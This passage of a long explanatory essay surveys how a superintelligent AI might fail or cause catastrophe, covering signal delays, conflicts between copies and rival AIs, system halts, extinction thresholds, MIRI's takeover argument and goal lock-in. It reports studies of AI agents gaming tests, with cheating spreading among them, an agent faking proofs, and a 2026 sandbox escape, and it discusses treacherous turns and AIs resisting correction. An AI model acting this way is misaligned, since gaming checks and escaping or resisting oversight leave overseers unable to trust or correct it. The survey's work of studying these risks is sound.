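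In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if AI systems began to grow more coherent as they grew more intelligent, people should worry more about misalignment in which a system pursues one wrong goal with great skill. By the measures that Graham and colleagues prefer, larger open models already give more consistent answers than smaller ones. This is at most a faint sign of the trend he described, because giving the same answer twice is much easier than pursuing the same goal for years.

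## What happens if a planet-wide system splits or stops?

Pursuing one goal for years is harder for a system that covers a planet, because its parts cannot all know the same things at the same time. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which would feel like most of a day to a mind that thinks a million times faster than people.

| Destination | Time for a signal to arrive | The same wait for a mind a million times faster |
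|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 19 hours |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| Mars, at its closest | 3 minutes | 6 years |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |

A reply takes just as long to come back. Nobody knows how fast a superintelligence would think, and one that thought at human speed would not have this problem on Earth.

### How large can one mind be?

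Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, studied the physical limits on enormous computers. He measured the effect of delay with a ratio:

S = length of the system ÷ (speed of its signals × time for one step)

S is roughly the number of steps one part can take while waiting for a signal from the other end. In a human brain, signals cross about 0.1 metres at 100 metres per second, and a step takes about a millisecond, so S is about 1. For the internet of 1999, it was about 3. One of Sandberg's imaginary machines, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material 9,000 kilometres in radius, whose parts switch in a trillionth of a second. Its S is about 40 billion. Another, Chronos, is only a 100-kilometre sphere of quark matter, but its S is billions of times higher than that of Zeus because its parts are so much faster.

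Sandberg estimates that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could stretch across 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's diameter, before delays slowed it down. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he calculates that a planet-sized computer can keep all its parts in step at only about 25 cycles a second. An ordinary chip completes about 40 million cycles in the time such a computer takes for one.

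A superintelligence could avoid most of this by staying small. Across a site one kilometre wide, even the million-times-faster mind would wait only what feels like about three seconds. But it is hard to remove heat from a small computer. According to the same post, a solid ball of processors that gives off 100 watts per cubic centimetre and cools only through its surface would melt if its radius exceeded about 29 centimetres. Pumped coolant allows a bigger ball, but the pipes take up space and lengthen the delays.

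Sandberg suggests that a large mind could stay unified by working in layers, as the brain does. Fast, low-level parts of the brain handle most perception and movement, and slower parts step in when needed. People still experience themselves as a single mind, and take credit for actions that began several hundred milliseconds before they were aware of them. Sandberg conjectures that a mind with more layers could be much larger and still be unified at the top level.

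### Delegates, copies and test versions

The lower layers of a brain can't plan a revolt. But a delegate running a base on Mars needs goals and the ability to plan, because it faces what feels like twelve years between a question and its answer. The longer the delay and the harder the job, the more the centre has to leave to the delegate.

Delay alone doesn't cause conflict. If two copies of a system both have the goal of maximising the number of paperclips in the world, neither gains by fighting the other, and each can predict fairly well what the other will do. They come into conflict if their goals refer to themselves, as with Salib's example of an AI whose goal is "paperclips that I make", or if one copy's goals change as it learns or rewrites itself. Turchin and Denkenberger add that parts of a single system could come to pursue its subgoals as competing goals. A part responsible for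 energy might compete for resources with a part responsible for defence, as government departments do.

Test versions are a more awkward case because, as Turchin and Denkenberger point out, a copy made for testing may have about the same resources as the original. An AI tests a new version because it isn't sure the version's goals are right, and the versions it most needs to switch off are the ones most likely to resist. A careful AI would therefore run its tests on a small, isolated computer, but like human developers now, it couldn't be sure that good behaviour in a test would last.

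A system with a strong centre is less likely to split, but it depends entirely on that centre. Turchin and Denkenberger think a looser design, like the internet's, would survive bugs better but would be more prone to wars between its parts.

### Would AI systems go to war?

Several rival AIs might also exist from the start. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed in 2018 that about 100 teams were trying to build human-level AI and that all would succeed within two years of each other. If the successes were evenly spaced, they would come about a week apart, which may be too little time for the first AI to get decisively ahead.

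A war between AIs could take the form of hacking or economic pressure, but open fighting would be the most dangerous for people. Its side effects could spread across the Earth, just as fallout and darkened skies from a nuclear war would reach countries that took no part. An AI that cared about people might put them in more danger, because a rival could threaten to release a deadly virus to make it give in. Two benevolent AIs could also fight. If one cared only about people and the other about all living things, each might find the other's plans appalling, though people would probably be fine under either.

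The usual reply is that war is wasteful, so very intelligent agents would find a bargain that both prefer to war. Suppose two AIs dispute resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40.

Clifton explains in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* how such a bargain can fail even between rational agents. One cause is private information. If each AI has a secret weapon and doesn't know about the other's, each might put its own chance of winning at 70 percent. Each then expects war to be worth 60, and no division of 100 gives both sides 60. Another cause is that promises may not be binding. An AI that expects a rival to overtake it next year has a reason to attack now, unless the rival can commit to sharing later.

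Advanced AIs might solve both problems in ways people can't. They could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires, so that neither side gives away its secrets. They could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an AI might change its own goals to make its promises and threats more believable. This would be an exception to the rule that a system guards its goal. Turchin and Denkenberger are less hopeful about inspection, because an AI could show its rival fake code.

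Clifton expects these solutions to be least reliable early on, when AIs may be able to start a destructive conflict but not yet able to inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. However capable AIs become, two of them could still go to war because each committed to a minimum demand before learning that the other had committed to an incompatible one. Training can also make AIs more willing to fight. If developers reward whichever agent beats its opponents, an agent can gain by harming the others even when it also loses something itself.

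*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that making each AI loyal to its owner would not be enough to prevent conflict between AIs, and warns against leaving the AIs to solve the problem themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that AIs could mediate disputes and monitor agreements, but that people who hand their conflicts over to AIs could also make those conflicts faster and larger.

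War therefore seems most likely between systems that are not far above human level, which makes it a doubtful example of a failure that only a superintelligence could have. Peace between AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people, because two AIs that cared nothing for people could agree on how to divide the Earth between them.

### Cheating that spreads

Copies of a system can also go wrong together without any conflict. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. The agents got programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not do the task properly. An agent counted as cheating if it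 made the faulty test pass anyway.

In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. This table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in four of them:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
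| An accepted cheat | 94% |

In some teams, 33 percent of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence included, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

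Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the others 2 percent. In smaller teams, warnings worked well until the system had accepted the cheat. After that, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

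These results are a good reason not to count a thousand copies as a thousand independent checks. They also suggest that a central checker's mistake can do more harm than one agent's, because agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission. The habit could carry over to new work. Within a single conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, where the record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had been empty as well. But the effect mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. It cheated 39 percent of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it had not. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty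 test every time.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems that no honest agent could fully pass, and the first cheat was usually planted. In a case described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent discovered for itself that it could redefine the symbols in a mathematical theorem so that the theorem became trivially true. A shared library automatically stored every accepted proof, other agents found the fake ones there, and the group soon "solved" all 34 of its remaining problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how strongly bad behaviour spreads in real incidents. In one incident, the agents probably found the message board where others shared exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

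Goals can spread too, though less easily. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a six-agent programming team a cause to promote. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale conservation and started a project on it. A message about AI dominating people spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. A superintelligence could presumably give its copies a better warning, but it might also face more persuasive ideas.

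### If the system stops

Halting means a system stops acting. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI that has taken over running the world and then halts. Power, transport, food production, medical implants and the defences against other AIs all stop with it. The cause might be a hardware fault, a botched rewrite, an endless loop or the philosophical despair that seemed unlikely earlier. The AI might also halt because it has finished the task it was built for.

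They support this with Alan Turing's proof that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Their conclusion that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt goes too far, because engineers can still prove that many particular programs will keep running. Engineers can also add a simple separate device that restarts a program when it goes silent.

Turchin and Denkenberger themselves think a late halt is improbable, and backups are a good reason to agree. Suppose a system has five copies, any one of which can keep everything going, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of halting in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five halt in the same year is 1 in 1,000 trillion. But if one fault in every hundred affects all the copies, the chance is about 1 in 100,000. Almost all the danger then comes from shared faults, so five copies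 of the same software protect people much less than five different designs would.

The system might also stop only at the centre. Turchin and Denkenberger worry that its robots would carry on without supervision, and that military drones could start wars or self-replicating machines could evolve in dangerous directions. Even machines that didn't change could be a serious obstacle. Drones guarding a power station, for example, might attack the engineers who came to restart it.

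### Could people manage without it?

Turchin and Denkenberger note that industries used to be able to run without computers and are losing that ability. They compare civilisation to an animal, in which a very small injury can kill every cell. The comparison is a fair warning about cities, and about places such as nuclear plants and dams that become dangerous when nobody maintains them. But it is too pessimistic overall, because small groups of people, unlike an animal's cells, can survive on their own by growing food.

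Past failures show how much recovery depends on what still works. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and operators had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. They had trained staff, hydroelectric stations that could start without the grid, and power lines from France and Morocco. After a planet-wide halt, no neighbouring system would be working to help. Recovery can also depend on whether people can reach the machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within hours, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days.

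These failures were short, and most of the world's industry kept running. A long halt would threaten the food supply. Denkenberger has worked on this problem separately, and was one of the writers of a 2016 conference paper on how to feed everyone if industry is disabled. A rough calculation shows why time matters so much. Suppose that people can survive on half of what the system used to deliver, because much of that went to waste or to farm animals. Deliveries fall to zero, then rise steadily as people take over the work, and reach the survival level after T days. The stores needed to cover the gap are

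½ × ½ × T = T/4 days of normal deliveries

Three months or so of stored food is enough if people take a year to reach that level, but they need two and a half years' worth if it takes ten. This assumes that the food reaches everyone, which it probably wouldn't without working transport.

How long people need to recover from a halt depends largely on what they still know how to do. If a country stops training grid engineers when the AI takes over, and a career lasts 40 years, about half of the engineers will still be of working age after 20 years and none after 40. A halt soon after the takeover might cause a terrible year, but one two generations later could leave people with machines that nobody understands.

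An AI that had kept people alive for that long would probably have roughly the right goals, and so a good reason to prepare for its own failure. It could stockpile supplies, keep manual controls working and teach people to use them. People might find the training tedious after decades without a fault, and an AI that respected their wishes might let them stop. In regular drills, one region at a time could run its own power and farms for a few weeks. This would reveal any lost skills while the rest of the world could still send food.

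## Which of these failures would kill everyone?

A planet-wide halt could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who grow their own food. Extinction requires much more. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, sets out what a catastrophe would have to do:

- kill virtually everyone, in all the different environments where people live
- leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children
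- outrun people's ability to understand the threat and respond to it.

Killing virtually everyone is harder than it sounds. A disaster that kills 99.99 percent of people leaves more than 800,000 alive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disaster could miss no more than one person in 1.6 million.

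Where people live also affects their chances of survival. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would cope with seven kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and pandemics. No place is resilient to all of them, but isolated islands that grow their own food tend to do well. However, unlike a volcano, a hostile AI could search for survivors.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the route to extinction into five steps. A harmful process has to affect the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to stop it, grow into a catastrophe for civilisation, and then prevent the survivors from persisting. Each step needs its own evidence, so showing that AI could do enormous damage is not enough to show that it could cause extinction. The paper also distinguishes extinction from two other permanent losses. Civilisation could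 collapse for good while some people lived on, or people could lose all influence over the future while remaining numerous and rich. For example, an AI that seized power and kept people as pets would have ended human control without causing extinction.

### Failures that allow a second try

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a failure benign if people can try again afterward and malignant if they can't. According to *Superintelligence 12*, reading group notes on the book, a malignant failure involves human extinction, while in many other failures the AI doesn't do much. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* uses a wider definition that includes permanent disasters people survive. Only a very capable machine could cause a malignant failure, so a project would first have to succeed in building one. Danaher, in a summary for the technology think tank IEET, explains that once a machine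 has a decisive advantage over every other intelligence, even a minor error in its goal could be fatal.

The reading group's notes compare a satnav that is wired wrongly, which probably won't work at all, with one that is given the wrong address, which will guide the driver efficiently to the wrong place. By this comparison, a machine that halts is like the miswired satnav, and the smile-counting machine is like the one with the wrong address. So is a machine that loses its goals while rewriting itself, because the damage may leave its ability to plan intact.

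Bostrom describes three types of malignant failure. In *perverse instantiation*, the machine achieves its goal in a way its makers never meant, as the smile-counting machine does. It may fully understand what they meant, but its goal is still to produce smiles. In *infrastructure profusion*, it turns most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal, like the machine that never stops counting its 32 paperclips. In *mind crime*, it simulates beings detailed enough to matter morally and then mistreats or deletes them.

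One commenter on the notes objected that mind crime doesn't fit Bostrom's definition, because it would not stop people from getting on with their lives and could easily happen twice. The objection seems right. Mind crime could be a terrible wrong, but it would not cause human extinction.

### The same failure, early and late

Whether a failure is benign often depends on when it happens. In this table, a system "holds great power" once people can no longer stop it or manage without it. The last column gives a rough judgement of whether the failure could kill everyone if it happens after that point.

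| Failure | Before the system holds great power | After it holds great power | Extinction if late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw in the goal | People notice the harm and patch the goal | It pursues the flawed goal with everything it controls | Quite possible |
| Treacherous turn | The attempt fails and people learn from it | Nobody can reverse the takeover | Quite possible |
| Wireheading, then guarding the reward | People shut it down | It takes energy and land that people need | Quite possible |
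| Goals lost in rewriting | People restore an earlier version | A powerful system has a goal nobody chose | Quite possible |
| Fixation on tiny probabilities | It gives strange advice, which people ignore | It may sacrifice everyone for a remote chance of something vast | Possible |
| Influence from imagined minds | It behaves oddly | It serves another mind's goals, which may or may not include sparing people | Possible |
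| War between AIs | They damage networks and markets | Side effects may reach the whole Earth | Possible |
| Wireheading, then inactivity | People repair a useless program | Everything it runs stops | Unlikely |
| Halting for other reasons | People restart it | Food, power and transport fail | Unlikely |
| Inconsistent mistakes | Accidents happen and people learn from them | Much larger accidents happen | Unlikely |

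In the first four rows of the table, the system still works. Killing the last few thousand scattered people would take either sustained effort or a lasting change to the planet. A system that has stopped could kill everyone only through what it leaves behind, such as armed drones or machines that copy themselves. A system that keeps making different mistakes is also unlikely to kill everyone, unless one of those mistakes ruins the whole planet.

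A system that goes inert early gives people a reprieve, but only until someone fixes the fault, and the repaired system may be capable of something worse. When Eurisko shut itself off, Lenat lost a night's work, but the same fault could cause a famine if it first appeared after a system had run the world's farms and power stations for forty years.

Dependence can also stop people from acting on a fault they know about. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical means to switch a system off, yet struggle to do so because it has no workable alternative. A system could therefore hold great power, in the table's sense, without seizing it.

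A failure early in an AI's development can be more dangerous than a later one. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a young AI with rivals close behind to choose simple, brutal methods, because it has no time to find better ones. A more advanced AI could probably take over without killing anyone. But a young AI may still need people to keep it running, in which case it could not kill them all without endangering itself.

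If late failures are usually worse, delaying the first one might seem a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk on her hands helps her climb higher, so she falls further. They argue that safety measures may likewise postpone AI's first serious failure until the system is more powerful. They present this as a puzzle but find it hard to refute.

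A safety measure that nearly always works can still increase the expected number of deaths. An event counts as a failure here if it directly kills at least 10,000 people. Suppose that without the measure, an early failure kills 10,000 people. With the measure, there is a 99 percent chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1 percent chance that a late failure kills all 8.2 billion people. The expected number of deaths is then 82 million with the measure and 10,000 without it.

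The argument's weak point is that it compares outcomes only up to the first failure. After an early disaster, people would probably go on building AI, so the later failure could still happen. The early disaster would save lives overall only if it made people stop or taught them how to avoid the later failure. The argument is a better objection to measures that hide a fault without removing it, such as penalising a model only for the cheating that developers can see.

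### A machine that works well towards the wrong goal

The best-known case for fear comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and from MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that both men reviewed. The essay concludes that the expected result of building a superintelligence with methods like today's is human extinction, and its argument doesn't depend on the machine malfunctioning.

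The argument starts from the claim that a system able to complete long, difficult tasks must keep working towards a result despite obstacles. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that will change any of its plans but always plays to win. Such a system treats people who try to correct it as obstacles, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis also implies.

MIRI then argues that the goal will almost certainly be wrong. Training may leave an AI with a goal that only happened to coincide with good behaviour during training, as with the key-collecting AI that Salib cites. MIRI compares training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, and they eventually invented junk food. By this reasoning, even the smile-counting machine is an optimistic example, because its makers gave it the goal they wrote down. MIRI adds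 that people would have to get the goal right on the first critical try.

The machine would also be able to win against humanity. MIRI imagines it as at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking each week. Experiments would slow them down, but they could plan carefully enough to need few, as the designers of space probes do.

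MIRI gives three reasons why such a machine would end up killing people:

- **Resources.** Air, water, sunlight and land are useful for almost any goal.
- **Rivalry.** People could threaten the machine by building a second superintelligence with different goals.
- **Side effects.** Machinery that copies itself could produce so much heat and waste that the Earth becomes uninhabitable within a few months.

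The claim about heat depends on how fast the machinery multiplies. People use about 20 terawatts of energy, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to match it. If it doubled every week, waste heat would match absorbed sunlight in about three months, provided the energy didn't come from sunlight already warming the Earth. At 2 percent annual growth, this would take more than four centuries. "A few months" is therefore possible in principle, but only if machines can copy themselves far faster than any industry now grows.

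The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Being smart, he says, is not the same as wanting something. MIRI could accept this and still reach its conclusion, because a system can take things in pursuit of a goal without any urge to dominate, as Stockfish does when it captures pieces. Pinker's objection is stronger against the assumption that the machine would pursue one goal without limit. A system that has several modest goals, or that works only on its current task, might gain little from using the whole planet.

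Others suggest that a superintelligence would keep people alive to trade with them. Under the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. MIRI replies that the law fails when the stronger side gains more by taking over than by trading. People stopped trading with horses once cars replaced them, and the horses' survival then depended on how much people cared about them.

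The example is less bleak than MIRI intends, because horses still exist. A little affection from a few people was enough to save the species. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that could use the rest would eventually give up very little by leaving the planet alone. It would give up much more at first, when all its factories were here. Turchin and Denkenberger add that the Earth is one of the best sources of many chemical elements in the solar system, though they think an AI is less likely to kill people directly for their atoms than people once assumed. They also describe an AI that moves into space and ignores people, then dims the Sun by building around it.

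MIRI's argument is therefore strongest for a machine that does not care about people at all. Slight concern for people might prevent extinction, but might not prevent a very bad future. Much of the disagreement is about whether training reliably produces even that much concern.

### Dangerous discoveries, whoever makes them

A superintelligence could also be dangerous if it did exactly what its users asked. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that the basic problem is the power such a system confers, whether people or the machine hold it. Deep knowledge of the world tends to be useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics, but also to nuclear weapons.

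Nielsen worries that nature may contain a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to end humanity. Bostrom calls the idea that such technologies exist the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. Nobody knows of one yet. Without AI, people might take centuries to find one, or never find one, but a superintelligence could greatly speed up the search, even if nobody was looking for a weapon.

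Few people want to end the world, and most of those who do lack the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s, had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and still failed. Suppose that one person in 100 million, or about 80 people worldwide, would kill everyone if they could. If only 10,000 specialists have the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the chance that at least one of them has the motive is about 1 in 10,000. If a widely available AI supplied the skill, all 80 would have it.

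Companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. Armies, open-source groups and rival companies will disagree about what a model should refuse, and removing its restrictions is much easier than building them. He also argues that much alignment work increases the danger, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development. He would rather people strengthened governance and defensive technology outside the AI companies.

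Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies deal with new dangers as they arise, as they did with the treaty that protected the ozone layer, and that they will have superintelligent help. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a case of early action, in which leading biologists called in 2024 for a halt to research on a dangerous kind of synthetic bacterium before anyone had made it. Nielsen still argues that institutions need time to adapt, and that a defence may be harder to find than the weapon.

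This argument is serious because it would hold even if alignment were solved. But it supports a broader worry than extinction. Nielsen uses "existential risk" to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people, and a weapon that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors. His criticism of alignment work also seems too sweeping, since an uncontrolled superintelligence could find and use the same discoveries.

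### How hard would it be?

Vermeer's team at RAND (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would try.

They concluded that a nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction by the other two means, though it would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need:

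1. An objective of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to get help from people and hide what it is doing until it succeeds.
4. The ability to keep going without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society collapsed.

The fourth requirement protects people for now. An AI that depends on people to run power stations and make computer chips would stop working soon after they died. This protection weakens as robots take over that work. It is also weaker against an AI that misjudges its own needs or doesn't care whether it survives.

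The first requirement is probably too strict, because in MIRI's account people can die as a side effect of something the machine is doing for another reason. The analysis also covered only known dangers, whereas a superintelligence might invent others, and it assumed that the AI has to hide from people who could stop it. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI already in control of the world could take as long as it liked. But secure control would also remove one motive for killing people, since they would no longer be rivals.

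RAND's result is good evidence that a weak or erratic AI would find it very hard to kill everyone with the means RAND studied, but it is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence that already runs the world's industry.

### What has happened so far

El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) that the case for extinction lacked evidence, because nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness in an AI acting on its own, or misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to correct. In El Louadi's view, talk of extinction mainly distracts people from the growing power of a few companies, which could be true even if the risk is real.

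A year later, the point about self-improvement partly stands. Nobody has shown the runaway process that Good described, even in coding agents that edit their own code. But El Louadi's description of AI models as "narrow" now looks wrong, given the mathematical proofs they produced in 2026. In support of the argument, El Louadi also cited diminishing returns: yearly gains on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025, while spending rose steeply. This evidence was weak from the start, because gains must shrink as scores approach the test's maximum of 100.

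The claim about strategic awareness has held up worst. The sandbox escape and the hacking by Claude models in 2026, and o3's earlier reasoning about a possible bluff, are more than the "ordinary statistical and architectural artefacts" that El Louadi saw in the models of 2025, though they do not amount to a long-term plan to take power.

Nobody has observed lethal misalignment that people could not correct. In the 2026 incidents, the companies noticed the problem and paused. This is mildly reassuring about present systems, but it can't settle the question, because a malignant failure would happen only once and leave nobody to record it. El Louadi is still right to ask for evidence, and people can look for it in the steps that would come before such a failure. They can measure how long AI systems could run without human workers, how quickly people notice a dangerous system, and whether essential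 services still work when someone switches the AI off.

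## What is the case that intelligent life will last and spread?

An AI that killed everyone might itself survive for millions of years and settle other stars. Arguments for a long future often combine two different hopes, that humanity will last and that intelligence of some kind will last.

The astronomer Carl Sagan wanted people to settle space so that humanity would survive, and Elon Musk gives the same reason for going to Mars. Yudkowsky and Soares also place their hope in humanity, and would count a universe full of paperclips as a total loss even if the machine that made them was brilliant and lasted forever. The roboticist Hans Moravec, by contrast, described intelligent robots as humanity's descendants in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and was content for them to inherit the future. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in 2023 that AI will inevitably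 succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of fearing it.

Some people want to satisfy both hopes. Forethought has argued in its newsletter that handing the future to AIs that pursue what is truly good could be desirable even if the result looked alien, partly because human values will change greatly anyway. It suggests, among other things, a deal in which present human values govern the region around Earth and the AIs use distant space to create as much value as possible.

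Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe partly as the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". By that wording, a thriving civilisation of machines with no people in it might not count as one. So evidence that intelligence will last is not always evidence that people will survive.

### Could anything reach other galaxies?

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send self-copying probes to every galaxy that such probes could still reach. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and to automate any task that can be done at all. An acorn weighing a gram can build a tree that makes more acorns, so they suppose that a 30-gram "replicator" could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. The project has four stages:

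1. Robots lay one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet.
2. They turn the material into solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which supply power for faster mining. Each batch takes five years to process and put in place, but because growth is exponential, Mercury is gone after about 31 years.
3. The collectors power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, which fire the probes.
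4. Each probe coasts to its galaxy, slows down with a small rocket, copies itself and sends probes to the stars there.

| Rocket used for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
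| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that the launchers get all the collectors' power. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of the galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the rockets and the dust between galaxies the weakest parts of the design. The rocket has to carry its own fuel, so

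launch mass = final mass × e^(artanh(v) ÷ u)

where v is the probe's speed and u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light. For fission, u is about 0.04, and a 30-gram replicator travelling at half the speed of light needs about 31 tonnes at launch. If the rocket got half as much energy from its fuel, it would need about 9,600 tonnes. That is 300 times as much, but the launches would still take less than a week.

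Dust is harder to deal with, because at 99 percent of the speed of light, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with about as much energy as an exploding grenade. At that speed, about 31 probes would have to set out for one to reach the furthest galaxies. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives about 700 trillion. Slower probes would do much better, but Armstrong and Sandberg accept that this much dust could make it hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies.

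A single group with the means could do this even if most of its civilisation had no wish to. Armstrong and Sandberg think some group would probably have a motive, such as spreading its religion, escaping from a stronger group, or occupying the galaxies before a rival did.

The calculation is good evidence that physics permits expansion, but weaker evidence that anyone will manage it, since nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from bare rock. It also gives much more support to the hope for intelligence than to the hope for humanity, because a 30-gram probe could carry people only as data.

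### Could a goal last for millions of years?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI about as capable as people would make it possible to build an institution that pursues one goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. *Lock-in* means that some important feature of the long-term future becomes settled. The paper mainly examines whether such an institution is feasible, and says much less about whether people would choose to build one.

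Past governments have fallen because leaders died, enemies invaded, supporters rebelled or new technologies changed what people valued. An AI official need not die, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. AIs that shared their government's goal would have no reason to join a coup.

The institution would also have to remember its goal exactly. The simplest way is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With eleven, it is wrong about once in 2.3 billion. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies all over the Earth and later on other planets.

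Perfect storage does not stop an AI from changing its mind as it learns. The institution could therefore start fresh copies of the original AI whenever it faced a hard decision, brief them in different ways and compare their answers. It could regularly reset its ordinary AI workers to a state it had already tested. If some argument kept changing the AIs' values, it could forbid them to consider it. At the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

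This avoids much of the danger of repeated rewriting, because the institution keeps returning to an unchanged original instead of relying on a long chain of successors. But Forethought assumes that people have already solved a fairly easy version of the alignment problem, in which the AIs doing the testing are at least as capable as the ones they test. For a stronger AI, Forethought suggests using many slightly weaker testers. That might work when the gap in capability is small, but it is much less convincing for a superintelligence far more capable than its testers.

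Forethought is most confident that a society could last millions of years on Earth, because even a completely stagnant one could do so. It also thinks it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, unless it met aliens.

The same methods would preserve a tyranny. Rulers whose soldiers, police and workers were all loyal AIs would not need anyone's consent, and could assign an AI to watch each person using a small fraction of the economy's capacity. The institution would not need people, so it could outlast humanity if its goal did not include keeping people alive. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore recommends keeping options open, for example by making new global agreements explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about who governs space.

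### Are all problems soluble?

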